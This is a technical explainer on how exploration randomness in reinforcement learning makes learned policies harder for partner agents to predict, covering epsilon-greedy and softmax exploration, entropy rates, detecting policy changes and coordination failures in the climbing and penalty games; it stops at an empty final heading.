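# Exploration randomness and the predictability of learned policies for other agents

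## Background: why learning agents act at random, and what others need to predict

Reinforcement learning is a way of building a decision-making program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. While it learns, it acts partly at random, because it has no other way to find out whether an action it rarely takes would earn more reward than the one it currently rates highest. When the agent is alone in a simulator, this randomness reduces only its own reward. When other agents or people share its environment, they have to act on a guess about what it will do next, and the randomness makes that guess less accurate.

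Two robots, A and B, approach a doorway from opposite sides, and only one can fit through at a time. Each chooses to go or wait at the same moment, and they share one score: 1 if exactly one goes, 0 if both wait, and −5 if they collide. If B expects A to go with probability p, the pair's average score is 1 − 6p if B goes and p if B waits. B should therefore go only if p is below 1/7, or about 14 per cent. Even with a clear view of the door and the other robot, B needs to predict what A will do to make the right choice.

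### Rewards, values and policies

The standard formal model of such a situation is the stochastic game. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states, the actions open to each agent, a reward for each agent, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. A state is the full configuration of the shared environment, here the positions of both robots. The transition function takes the actions of all the agents as input, so the result of A's move also depends on B's move. The agents may have the same goal, opposed goals, or partly overlapping goals.

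A policy is the rule that gives an agent's probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a feel for it: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it. The action value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest algorithms, keeps an estimate of this number for every state and action and corrects it after each step:

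$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state and η is a small learning rate. The greedy action is the one with the highest current estimate.

The update changes only the estimate for the action the agent took, so a purely greedy agent may never learn that another action is better. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of a greedy shopper who always takes the same known route to the supermarket. Suppose that route takes 20 minutes and an untried one takes 12. The shopper never tries the faster route, so they keep taking the slower one. (An agent that starts with very optimistic estimates for every action avoids this for a while, because each disappointing result leads it to try another action.) The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy for a single agent therefore assumes that the agent explores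 enough.

### How agents explore

An exploratory action is one that an agent takes to gather information, whatever it currently estimates to be best. The simplest recipe is epsilon-greedy: with probability ε the agent picks uniformly at random among all its actions, and otherwise it takes the greedy one. With |A| actions available, this gives

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/|A| & \text{if } a \text{ is greedy}\\ \varepsilon/|A| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

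At ε = 0.1 with two actions, the greedy action has probability 0.95 if the random action is drawn uniformly from both. *Learning to Play* draws the random action only from the non-greedy ones, which lowers that probability to 0.90.

Softmax exploration, also known as Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of an action depend on how good it looks:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s,a')/\tau)}$$

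The temperature τ sets the amount of randomness. Near zero the policy is almost greedy, and at high values it is almost uniform. *Reinforcement Learning* compares the two schemes on a choice between two actions, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1:

| Estimated value of action 1 | Estimated value of action 2 | Chance of action 2, epsilon-greedy | Chance of action 2, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
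| 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 4.90 | 5.10 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 5.05 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 7.00 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The two schemes are hard to predict in different situations. An observer who knows the epsilon-greedy agent's greedy action can predict its choice correctly 95 per cent of the time in every row. But the agent's usual action flips between the third row and the fourth, even though the estimates barely change. The softmax agent's action probabilities change gradually. An observer can predict its choice easily when one action is clearly better, but does little better than chance when the two are close.

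Another approach changes the objective itself. An entropy bonus pays the agent for being random, so that it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t+\alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big],\qquad H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

The entropy H is zero when the agent always picks the same action and largest when it picks uniformly, and α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. Take a single decision between rewards of 4 and 6 with α = 1. Always choosing the 6 scores 6.00. Choosing it 88 per cent of the time lowers the average reward to 5.76, but the entropy bonus adds 0.37, and the total of 6.13 is the best possible score. (For one isolated decision, the optimum is exactly the softmax policy with τ = α.) More training will not make this agent less random, because the random policy is optimal at this value of α, so engineers have to lower α instead.

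Where actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle or the torque on a joint, there is often no list to draw from. A common solution is to learn one preferred action μ(s) for each state and to add noise to it:

$$a = \mu(s) + \xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The random term ξ comes from a bell curve of width σ, so most exploratory actions are close to the preferred one and large deviations are rare.

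Crude exploration methods remain common even though more refined ones exist. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) listed epsilon-greedy, softmax and entropy bonuses as the most common strategies at the time, and *MaxInfoRL* (2024) still counts the first two among the most commonly used. These methods assume almost nothing about the task, and under epsilon-greedy every sequence of actions is possible, though some are extremely unlikely. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the chance of ten non-greedy actions in a row is about one in ten trillion. The agent therefore tends to stay near its usual path, which limits what it discovers. Its deviations are also hard for observers to predict, because the agent makes a new random draw at every step, so a deviation at one step gives no information about whether it will deviate at the next.

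### Training policy and deployed policy

Much of this randomness need never reach the system's eventual users. The clearest case is best-arm identification, in which an agent tests several options over a fixed budget of trials, and a separate terminal policy then selects the option that appears best. Only the testing phase is random. Most reinforcement learning separates learning from final use less sharply. Designers typically start with a large ε or a high temperature and shrink it as learning goes on, which *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) already described as usual practice. At deployment, they can switch to the greedy action or drop the noise term.

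How an agent behaves after its exploration is turned off depends partly on the algorithm that trained it. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn about one policy while the agent follows another. Because its update uses the maximum estimated value over the next actions, it values each action as if the agent will act greedily from the next step on, however randomly the agent actually behaves. An on-policy method such as SARSA estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random actions. A robot that learns this way near a ledge learns to keep its distance, because a random step could take it over the edge. It still keeps its distance after the randomness is turned off, unless it keeps learning.

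Methods for training several agents also differ in which agents may share information, and when. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) sorts these methods by whether training, execution, or both are centralised. In independent learning, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations and treats the others as part of the environment. Centralised training lets agents share information that they will not have when deployed, such as one another's observations or policies. The most common arrangement combines centralised training with decentralised execution, in which each agent acts only on its own observations.

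Centralised training needs a training phase, usually in a simulator. Without one, Amato points out, the agents must learn independently and online. The distinction between the two policies then does not protect a partner from exploration, and robot B has to deal with robot A's exploratory moves in the real doorway. Even with a simulator, teammates who learn together encounter each other's training policies throughout training, which shapes what they learn.

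### Three reasons why a policy is hard to anticipate

Exploration noise is the randomness that exploratory actions add to what other agents observe and to the rewards they receive. Other things can also make a forecast wrong, and it helps to distinguish exploration noise from two that look much the same from outside.

An agent's current policy can itself be random. Suppose A's greedy action at the doorway is to wait, and B knows A's policy exactly. If A explores with ε = 0.2, it goes 10 per cent of the time. B should still go, but the average score drops from 1 to 0.4. At ε = 0.3, A goes 15 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold of 1/7, so B does better to wait, even though A also waits 85 per cent of the time. The average score is then 0.15. B chooses the best response in both cases, so the lower scores are due to A's exploration.

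A's policy may also still be changing. As A updates its estimates, its greedy action may switch from waiting to going, and B's record of A's past behaviour then describes a policy A no longer follows. B is usually learning too, and its changes alter what is best for A. From each agent's point of view, the environment keeps changing, which is called nonstationarity. Amato notes that independent Q-learning may fail to converge for this reason, and that the conditions under which it does converge are an open question.

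Finally, a policy can follow a convention that the observer does not know. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if all partners use the same one. At the doorway, "the robot from the north goes first" and "the robot from the south goes first" both score a perfect 1. Amato describes the same problem in terms of action values. Agents can each have correct values but break a tie between two actions in incompatible ways. A north-first robot on the north side and a south-first robot on the south side collide every time, even though neither acts at random.

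How much further observation helps B depends on the case. If A's policy is frozen but A still explores, a thousand recorded crossings let B estimate very accurately that A goes 10 per cent of the time, but they don't help B predict at which crossings A will go. If A is still learning, the oldest records may make B's predictions worse. If A merely follows a convention B doesn't know, B can learn it from one or two crossings, but has none to learn from when they first meet.

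Amato reports that every fully cooperative problem has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. In principle, then, a team can end up acting without randomness and perform just as well, so exploration noise is part of learning but isn't needed for the finished task. In a competitive game such as rock-paper-scissors, however, a player whose next move is easy to forecast will lose to any opponent who forecasts it.

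### Predictability and legibility

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) observe in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* that ordinary training gives agents no incentive to follow predictable trajectories, and that entropy bonuses often push them toward unpredictable ones. They call an agent predictable if its next state is easy to infer from its past states while its policy stays fixed, so the definition excludes agents that are still learning. They measure predictability by the entropy rate, the average uncertainty per step about the next state given the past ones.

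Roboticists tend to start from the agent's goal rather than its past behaviour. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines predictable motion as what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. Both senses fit one definition of predictability, which is how well an observer who knows the agent's past behaviour or its goal can forecast what it will do next. Legibility concerns the opposite inference, which is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the agent's goal from what it has done so far.

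A predictable movement, meaning one that an observer who knows the goal would expect, doesn't always reveal the goal to an observer who doesn't know it. It does when only one goal could explain the movement, but it may not when there are several. For example, when a robot hand reaches for a green object with a red one beside it, the straight path is the predictable one, but for much of the way it could almost as well lead to the red object. If the hand swings out to the side away from the red object, its goal is clear early on, but an observer who knew the goal wouldn't have expected the detour.

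A small calculation puts numbers on this. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model an observer who expects efficient motion, so that a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost C rises, and predictability is exp(−C). The same observer infers the goal by Bayes' rule. If S is the start, Q the hand's present position and C\* the cost of the cheapest path between two points, a simplified version of their rule, which counts only the cheapest way to finish the movement, is

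$$P(G\mid \text{path so far})\;\propto\; P(G)\,\exp\!\big(C^*_{S\to G}-C_{\text{so far}}-C^*_{Q\to G}\big)$$

Suppose cost is path length, the green object is 10 units ahead and 2 to the right, the red one is 10 ahead and 2 to the left, and both are equally likely targets at the start. When the hand is halfway along the straight path to the green object, the observer gives that object a probability of 0.68. If the hand has instead moved to a point 5 ahead and 3 to the right, the probability is 0.88. This detour makes the whole movement about 7 per cent longer and roughly halves its predictability score.

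The 2013 experiments supported the claim that the two properties can conflict. In the later user studies, the robot often had to depart from the expected path to convey its intent, but departing too far confused people and made them less confident about what it was doing. Exploration noise also causes unexpected movement, but without helping to convey intent. A random jerk toward the red object surprises an observer who knows the robot's goal and misleads one who is still inferring it.

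## How exploration noise limits what a partner can forecast

Suppose that an observer has a complete and correct copy of an agent's policy. The agent chooses among five actions by epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. It therefore takes the greedy action with probability 0.9 + 0.1/5 = 0.92, and each of the other four with probability 0.02. The observer does best to forecast the greedy action at every step, and will still be wrong 8 per cent of the time. As with the recorded doorway crossings, more data won't help. The agent decides when to deviate with a random number generator, and nothing in the situation affects the draw. (An observer who also had the generator's seed could forecast every step, but the seed is not part of the policy.)

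If an observer simulates the agent by running its own copy of the policy, including the random draws, the simulated action matches the real one only about 85 per cent of the time, rather than 92 per cent, because both the agent and the simulation sometimes deviate.

A partner often needs several correct forecasts in a row, for example when two robots carry a table around a series of corners. With an error rate of 8 per cent, the chance of ten correct forecasts in a row is 0.92¹⁰, or about 0.43. The chance of 100 in a row is about 1 in 4,200.

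### The entropy rate

The entropy H that some training methods reward also measures an observer's uncertainty about a single step. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For this agent the entropy is

$$0.92\log_2\frac{1}{0.92}+4\times 0.02\log_2\frac{1}{0.02}\approx 0.11+0.45=0.56\ \text{bits.}$$

The agent's choice of action has an entropy of 0.56 bits, compared with a maximum of 2.32 bits for five actions. About four fifths of the 0.56 bits comes from the four actions the agent rarely takes.

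The entropy of a sequence is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each given the steps before it. The sequence's probability is the product of the steps' conditional probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Epsilon-greedy draws are independent, so ten steps have 5.6 bits of entropy, as much uncertainty as a choice among 49 equally likely sequences.

The entropy rate extends this to an agent that moves through different states. A fixed policy in a fixed environment produces a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. Write P(x,y) for the probability of moving from state x to state y. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the uncertainty about the next state the local entropy of x:

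$$\ell(x)=-\sum_y P(x,y)\log_2 P(x,y)$$

The entropy rate is the total entropy of a long path divided by its number of steps. When the chain settles into a stable long-run pattern, in which it spends a share μ(x) of its time in each state x, this is the weighted average of the local entropies:

$$h=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}H(X_0,\dots,X_T)=\sum_x \mu(x)\,\ell(x)$$

For example, a robot at a junction of five corridors picks one with the probabilities above, so the local entropy there is 0.56 bits. Each corridor leads back to the junction after three more steps and has only one way forward, so the local entropy inside it is zero. The robot spends a quarter of its steps at the junction, which gives an entropy rate of 0.14 bits per step. It may well draw random actions in the corridors too, but if they all have the same result, an observer predicting the robot's position can ignore them.

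The entropy rate doesn't measure how serious a wrong forecast is. A random step into an empty corner and a random step into a teammate's path add the same amount to it if they are equally likely.

### Several agents exploring at once

A partner in a team has to anticipate everyone else, and the chance that all of them behave as expected shrinks with every member. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, call the probability that at least one agent explores at a given step the global exploration. If each of n agents explores independently with probability ε, it is

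$$\psi = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If two agents explore independently at ε = 0.05, the probability that at least one explores on a given step is 0.0975. With ten agents, it is 0.40. An exploratory draw sometimes selects the greedy action, so the share of steps with a visible deviation is slightly smaller, about 34 per cent for ten agents with five actions each.

Turning the formula around gives the rate that each agent must keep to if the group is to stay below a chosen level:

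$$\varepsilon = 1-(1-\psi)^{1/n}$$

To keep the chance that at least one of ten agents explores on a given step at 10 per cent, each agent's ε must stay near 0.01. Each agent then learns more slowly, because with five actions it tries any particular non-greedy action about once in 480 steps, compared with once in 100 at ε = 0.05. The number of combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so larger teams have more to explore even though each agent must explore less often.

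Matignon and colleagues kept global exploration, ψ, near 0.1 in most of their experiments. For a simulated surface of 270 small actuators that jointly push an object towards a goal, they set ε to 0.0005, which makes ψ about 0.13. But at most 16 actuators can act on the object at once, and the chance that any of them explores is about 0.8 per cent. A partner making a forecast should therefore set n to the number of agents that can affect the outcome, which may be far smaller than the team.

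### Telling exploration from a changed policy

The discussion so far assumes that the observer knows the agent's policy. If the agent is still learning, an unexpected action may be a single exploratory step, which the observer should ignore, or the first sign of a new policy, which the observer should adapt to.

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence the observer needs. Suppose that, before the agent with five actions deviated, the observer gave a probability of 0.001 to one particular other action having become the greedy one. An unchanged agent takes that action with probability 0.02, and a changed one with probability 0.92. Each time the observer sees that action, the odds of a change go up by a factor of 0.92/0.02 = 46. The table gives the probability of a change at three exploration rates, assuming the agent faces the same situation each time and any change came before the first deviation.

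| Identical deviations in a row | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 68% | 3% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 99% | 18% |

At ε = 0.5 the factor is only 6, and the observer needs six identical deviations to pass 95 per cent. Exploration therefore makes each step harder to forecast and also means that a partner takes longer to recognise a real change.

A single return to the old greedy action divides the odds that the greedy action has changed by 46, which cancels one deviation. Three deviations to three different actions are weak evidence of a new greedy action, but they do suggest that the agent has started to explore more. An agent at ε = 0.1 deviates three times in a row with a probability of 0.05 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent at ε = 0.5. The observer's starting probability also matters. If the agent is learning fast and the observer starts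 from 0.01 instead of 0.001, the probability that the greedy action has changed rises to 32 per cent after one deviation at ε = 0.1 and 96 per cent after two.

An observer that acts on weak evidence may respond to changes that did not happen. At ε = 0.1, if it declares a change after any two identical deviations, an unchanged agent will trigger a false alarm about once in 625 steps. If the observer then changes its own behaviour, the other agent has a real change to deal with.

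Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, built a detector that works from observed actions alone. It holds a bank of policies that the opponent might follow and a trained response to each. When the opponent takes an action to which the assumed policy gives probability p, the detector records an error of 1 − p. If the opponent really follows that policy, the average error is

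$$\sum_{a} p_a(1-p_a)$$

The detector assumes that an opponent that has switched to an unknown policy is equally likely to take any of its n actions, which gives an average error of (n − 1)/n. It keeps a running total that decays at each step so that ordinary randomness doesn't accumulate. When the total passes a threshold, the detector switches to the response for the most probable policy.

With five actions, this rule gives an expected error of 0.8 after a switch. For an epsilon-greedy agent that has not switched, the expected error is 0.15 at ε = 0.1, which is easy to distinguish from 0.8, but 0.60 at ε = 0.5. At ε = 1 it is also 0.8, so the detector cannot distinguish a switch from no switch. The assumption of equal likelihood is cautious, because if the agent at ε = 0.1 moved to a new greedy action, the expected error would be 0.96. In a predator-prey game with sudden changes of policy,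 the method outperformed agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. However, it needs the candidate policies in advance, and a partner that is still learning may move to a policy that is not among them.

Older methods learn a model of the opponent during play. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes one called MDP-CL, which learns its first model by acting at random for a set number of rounds. It later learns a second model, and if the two differ by more than a threshold, it discards both and starts again with random actions. Each suspected change therefore sets off a new burst of exploration by the observer, which could in turn look like a change to the other agent. DriftER, a related method, tracks how often its learned model predicts wrongly and is guaranteed to detect a switch with high probability. Both methods need the opponent to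 keep its policy fixed while they learn. Mridul and colleagues point out that an opponent that switches too often appears random to such methods.

### Fresh noise and sustained exploration

All these figures assume that the agent makes a new random draw at every step. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* proposes a variant in which the agent instead picks an exploratory action with probability ε and repeats it for a random number of steps before returning to its usual policy. The paper's goal is better exploration, and it does not discuss observers, but the change has a large effect on what they can forecast.

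Suppose each bout lasts exactly ten steps, the observer knows this, and the agent still spends 10 per cent of its time exploring. The observer cannot tell in advance when a bout will start, but once one has begun, it can forecast the remaining nine steps with certainty. The uncertainty falls from 0.56 bits per step to about 0.08. If each bout instead has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each step, the uncertainty is about 0.12 bits per step.

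The distributions of bout lengths that worked especially well were inspired by foraging animals. Most bouts are short and a few are very long. If the probability of a bout of k steps is proportional to 1/k², for example, the chance of another exploratory step is 39 per cent after one step and 90 per cent after ten, so the observer's forecast gets better the longer the bout has lasted.

Designers want sustained exploration, though, because it takes the agent further from its usual path. In an open grid where the greedy policy moved straight down, an agent with fresh noise hardly ever left a narrow band around that path, even at ε = 0.5. A partner that only needs to know roughly where the agent will be may therefore prefer fresh noise. For a grid agent that can move in four directions or stay put, with ε = 0.1, sideways position after 100 steps typically varies by about 2 cells under fresh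 noise, because the random steps partly cancel out. With the same share of exploration in bouts of ten steps, it varies by about 6 cells.

A long exploration bout also looks much like a new policy. An observer who wrongly assumes that the noise is drawn afresh at each step will be 99 per cent sure of a policy change after three identical deviations, even though the agent may be only three steps into a bout. An observer who knows that bouts last ten steps will be about 30 per cent sure at the first deviation and learn almost nothing from the next nine, because a bout and a new policy predict the same action. After the eleventh identical action, this observer will be more than 99 per cent sure. Knowing about the bouts therefore lets the observer forecast the next step well, but detecting a policy change takes longer.

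*State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found fixed distributions of bout lengths ineffective in complex tasks, especially those with a lot of physical contact, and reported better results when the length depended on how novel the current state was to the agent. This probably makes the agent harder to forecast than a fixed distribution would, since an observer would need to know which states the agent had already visited.

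### Deterministic policies

Removing all exploration doesn't guarantee a predictable agent. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that under a deterministic policy, the entropy rate equals the average randomness of the environment's response to the agent's actions. This is zero only if the environment is also deterministic, at least in the states the agent keeps visiting.

In one of the pursuit games that Matignon and colleagues used, two predators chase a prey across a grid. A predator moves as intended with probability 0.8, and otherwise the game applies a random action. If that action is drawn uniformly from all five possible actions, a predator with a deterministic policy still has about 0.95 bits of uncertainty in each move, more than the exploring agent at the start of this section. Adding exploration at ε = 0.05 raises this only to 1.09 bits, so switching exploration off in an environment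 this noisy does little to help a partner predict the predator's moves. The prey also moves at random, so a predator that reacts to it will change course in ways that nobody could forecast several steps ahead, even with a deterministic policy.

The entropy rate also assumes an observer who already knows the transition probabilities, but a real partner has to learn them. With two possible actions in each of 20 states, there are about a million deterministic policies. A partner that has watched the agent in ten of those states can forecast it perfectly there, but 1,024 policies still fit what it has seen. Unless the partner has some idea of what the agent is trying to do, it can only guess about the other ten states. The agent's choices will also look random to the partner if they depend on something only the agent can observe, such as its own sensor reading.

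## How teammates' exploration misleads learners who share a reward

An agent that mistakes a partner's exploration for a changed policy predicts that partner badly. If the agent is also learning from a shared reward, the mistake changes its own policy too. In a fully cooperative task, all agents receive the same reward, so one agent's random action lowers the reward that every other agent uses to judge its own action. Independent learners usually can't see the random action, only that an action of theirs that used to earn a high reward has now earned a low one.

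Matignon and colleagues call this the alter-exploration problem and describe it as a vicious circle. When one agent explores and the reward falls, its teammates adjust their estimates as if their own actions had become worse, and switch to other actions. The first agent has returned to its usual policy, but that policy now earns little reward because the teammates have changed their actions, so the first agent changes too. The team may therefore lose a good joint policy even though no agent's policy had changed when the reward first fell.

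### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a small game that shows how this happens. Two agents each choose a, b or c at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
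| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is (a, a), with a reward of 11. The reward for (b, b) is only 7, but it is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. Action c avoids a penalty whatever the other agent does.

Suppose the pair has learned to play (a, a), and both agents value a at 11, c at 5 and b at some very low number. Both use a learning rate of 0.9, the rate Matignon and colleagues used for plain Q-learning in this game. Agent 2 now explores b once, and both receive −30. Agent 1's estimate for a drops to 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 30 = −25.9, so it switches to c. Agent 2 returns to a, receives 0, lowers its own estimate for a to 1.1, and then also switches to c. One exploratory action has moved the pair from a payoff of 11 to 5, and it will stay at c until further exploration moves it.

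A learning rate of 0.1 prevents this. One payoff of −30 lowers agent 1's estimate for a to 6.9, which is still above 5. Two in a row lower it to 3.2, and agent 1 switches to c, but it earns nothing there because agent 2 is still playing a. After five rounds, agent 1's estimate for c has fallen below 3.2 and it goes back to a. Agent 2's estimate for a has only fallen to 6.5 by then, so both agents are playing a again. Matignon and colleagues recommend a learning rate of about 0.1 when the global exploration, the chance that at least one agent explores, is also 0.1. They point out that a team can't use a learning rate of 1 even when the game itself has no randomness, although a single agent could. With a low rate, however, agents take longer to respond when a teammate's policy really has changed.

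### Why the safe action looks best

Most pairs of plain Q-learners never reach (a, a) in the first place. Early in training, agents choose almost at random. Against a partner that picks each action a third of the time, agent 1's actions are worth

$$Q_1(a)=\frac{11-30+0}{3}=-6.33,\qquad Q_1(b)=\frac{-30+7+6}{3}=-5.67,\qquad Q_1(c)=\frac{0+0+5}{3}=1.67$$

Agent 1 therefore learns that c is best and that a, which it needs for the best outcome, is worst. Agent 2's values are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so it settles on c too. These estimates are accurate averages, and more data from the same partner would only confirm them. Matignon and colleagues call an equilibrium shadowed when one agent deviating from it alone can lead to a lower reward than any deviation from some safer outcome. Learners then settle for an action that does reasonably well against arbitrary partners, a failure called relative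 overgeneralisation.

The pair may not stay at (c, c), because agent 1 would get 6 rather than 5 by playing b against a partner that plays c. Whether it discovers this depends on how much agent 2 explores. If agent 2 is greedy on c and uses epsilon-greedy exploration, it plays c with probability 1 − 2ε/3 and each of the others with probability ε/3. For agent 1 this gives

$$Q_1(b)=6\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{3}\Big)+(7-30)\frac{\varepsilon}{3}=6-\frac{35\varepsilon}{3},\qquad Q_1(c)=5\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{3}\Big)=5-\frac{10\varepsilon}{3}$$

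Action b is better only if 25ε/3 is less than 1, so ε must be below 0.12. Above that level, the occasional −30 from agent 2's exploration outweighs the extra point b usually earns.

Once agent 1 has moved to b, agent 2 would earn 7 rather than 6 by following. But the same calculation for agent 2 shows that it prefers b only if agent 1's ε is below 3/37, or about 0.08. At ε = 0.1 the pair therefore remains with agent 1 on b and agent 2 on c. If exploration shrinks over time, both moves eventually happen, as Claus and Boutilier observed in their simulations. The agents almost always started at (c, c), one moved to b, the other followed, and they stayed at (b, b).

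Less exploration doesn't lead the agents to (a, a). Against a partner that plays a with probability p and otherwise b, agent 1's action a is worth 41p − 30, while c is worth 0. Agent 1 should switch to a only if its partner already plays a at least 73 per cent of the time, and the partner faces much the same calculation. Exploration keeps the agents from finding this best outcome, but it would do much less harm once they had reached it. With a low learning rate, both agents would keep preferring a until ε passed about 0.52.

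Observing each other's actions does not by itself solve this problem. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which see what their partner did and keep a separate value for each combination of actions. Such an agent can learn that (a, a) gives a reward of 11. But when it chooses an action, it weights these values by how often its partner has played each action, which brings back roughly the same averages. In a simple coordination game, these agents did only slightly better than independent learners.

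### Penalties and exploration schedules

Matignon and colleagues tested several algorithms on the climbing game, running 500 trials of each and checking after each trial whether the two agents' greedy actions together formed the best outcome, (a, a). Plain Q-learning reached it in only 16 per cent of trials, even though the researchers had tuned the exploration settings by trial and error to give every algorithm its best result.

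A multi-state game named after Boutilier isolates the effect of the penalty for mismatched actions. Agent 1 can take a safe route with a reward of 7, or a route on which both agents must then choose the same one of two actions to get the best reward. If their actions differ, they receive k. Both agents explored at a constant ε of 0.05 for 10,000 steps. With k = 0, plain Q-learning found the best route in all 200 trials. With k = −100, it found the best route in 6 per cent of trials and took the safe route in the rest. Before the agents have agreed on an action, their choices differ about half the time, so with k = −100 each early attempt at the riskier route loses them about 50 points on average from penalties alone.

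The penalty game, also from Claus and Boutilier, combines such penalties with a choice between two conventions. The shared reward is 10 for (a, a) or (c, c), 2 for (b, b), and k when one agent plays a and the other plays c. All other outcomes give 0. Against a random partner, a and c each have an expected reward of (10 + k)/3 and b has 2/3, so the safe action b looks best whenever k is below −8. As Claus and Boutilier increased the penalty towards −100, fewer pairs converged to (a, a) or (c, c).

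Designers often hope that reducing exploration over time will solve the problem, since random teammates become consistent as exploration fades. Claus and Boutilier argue that, with a suitable schedule, learners in such games almost surely reach some equilibrium, although not necessarily the best one. A suitable schedule is hard to find in practice. Matignon and colleagues tested plain Q-learning on the penalty game with k = −100, running 1,000 trials of 3,000 rounds for each schedule. They used softmax exploration and multiplied the temperature by a fixed factor after each round. The third column of the table is calculated from the schedule.

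| Starting temperature | Factor per round | Rounds until the temperature reaches 10 | Trials ending at a best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 59 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 618 | 61.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.995 | 1,240 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 0.997 | 2,068 | 96.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | 3,104 | 73.4% |
| 500 | 0.995 | 780 | 85.3% |
| 100 | 0.995 | 459 | 84.8% |

Changing only the schedule moved the success rate between 0 and 96.6 per cent. At a factor of 0.9, the agents stop exploring after a few dozen nearly random rounds, when b still looks far better than a or c. At 0.998, the temperature is still about 12 when the trial ends, so the agents are probably still disturbing each other's estimates. The starting temperature made hardly any difference at a factor of 0.995. A designer can't tell from the game in advance that 0.997 will work and 0.99 will often fail.

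A slow schedule also has a drawback. Claus and Boutilier explain that agents can move to a better outcome only if one of them tries the new action often enough while its partner keeps playing the same one. Each move takes longer as exploration declines. If the learning rate declines too, the agents need more and more experience to overturn their early estimates.

### Learners that discount bad results

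Another approach is for agents to learn less from low rewards when a teammate's exploration probably caused them.

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, goes furthest by ignoring every result that is worse than expected. It raises an estimate when a result is better. In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates end up at 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c, which are the highest payoffs each action can bring. A teammate's exploration can't lower any of them. To settle on a convention when several outcomes are equally good, each agent keeps its current action until another action has a strictly higher estimate. Matignon and colleagues note that this algorithm provably finds an optimal joint policy in any deterministic cooperative game, and it succeeded in every trial of the ordinary climbing game.

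Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. It uses a high learning rate η₊ for good news and a lower one, η₋, for bad news:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases}Q(s,a)+\eta_+\,\delta & \text{if } \delta\ge 0\\ Q(s,a)+\eta_-\,\delta & \text{if } \delta<0\end{cases}\qquad \delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

With the survey's values of 0.1 and 0.01, each downward correction counts a tenth as much as an upward one. An estimate settles roughly where the two pulls balance. For action a against a random partner, this happens when

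$$0.1\,(11-Q)=0.01\,(Q+30)+0.01\,(Q-0),$$

so Q is about 6.7, compared with the true average of −6.33. Action b settles near 4.8 and c near 4.2, so agent 1 now prefers a. Repeating the calculation for agent 2 shows that both agents prefer a only if η₋ is less than about a seventh of η₊. A higher η₋ leaves them with the safe action, while a lower one makes them more credulous. Matignon and colleagues found that the right value depends on how much the teammates explore, which means that designers have to tune η₋ and the exploration schedule together.

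Agents also need to be able to leave a safe outcome, and tolerating noise doesn't ensure that they can. According to the survey, WoLF-PHC, an algorithm that changes its policy slowly when it is doing well and quickly when it is doing badly, copes well with teammates' exploration. It still failed in every trial of the climbing game because it values actions by the same averages as plain Q-learning.

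### When the environment is random too

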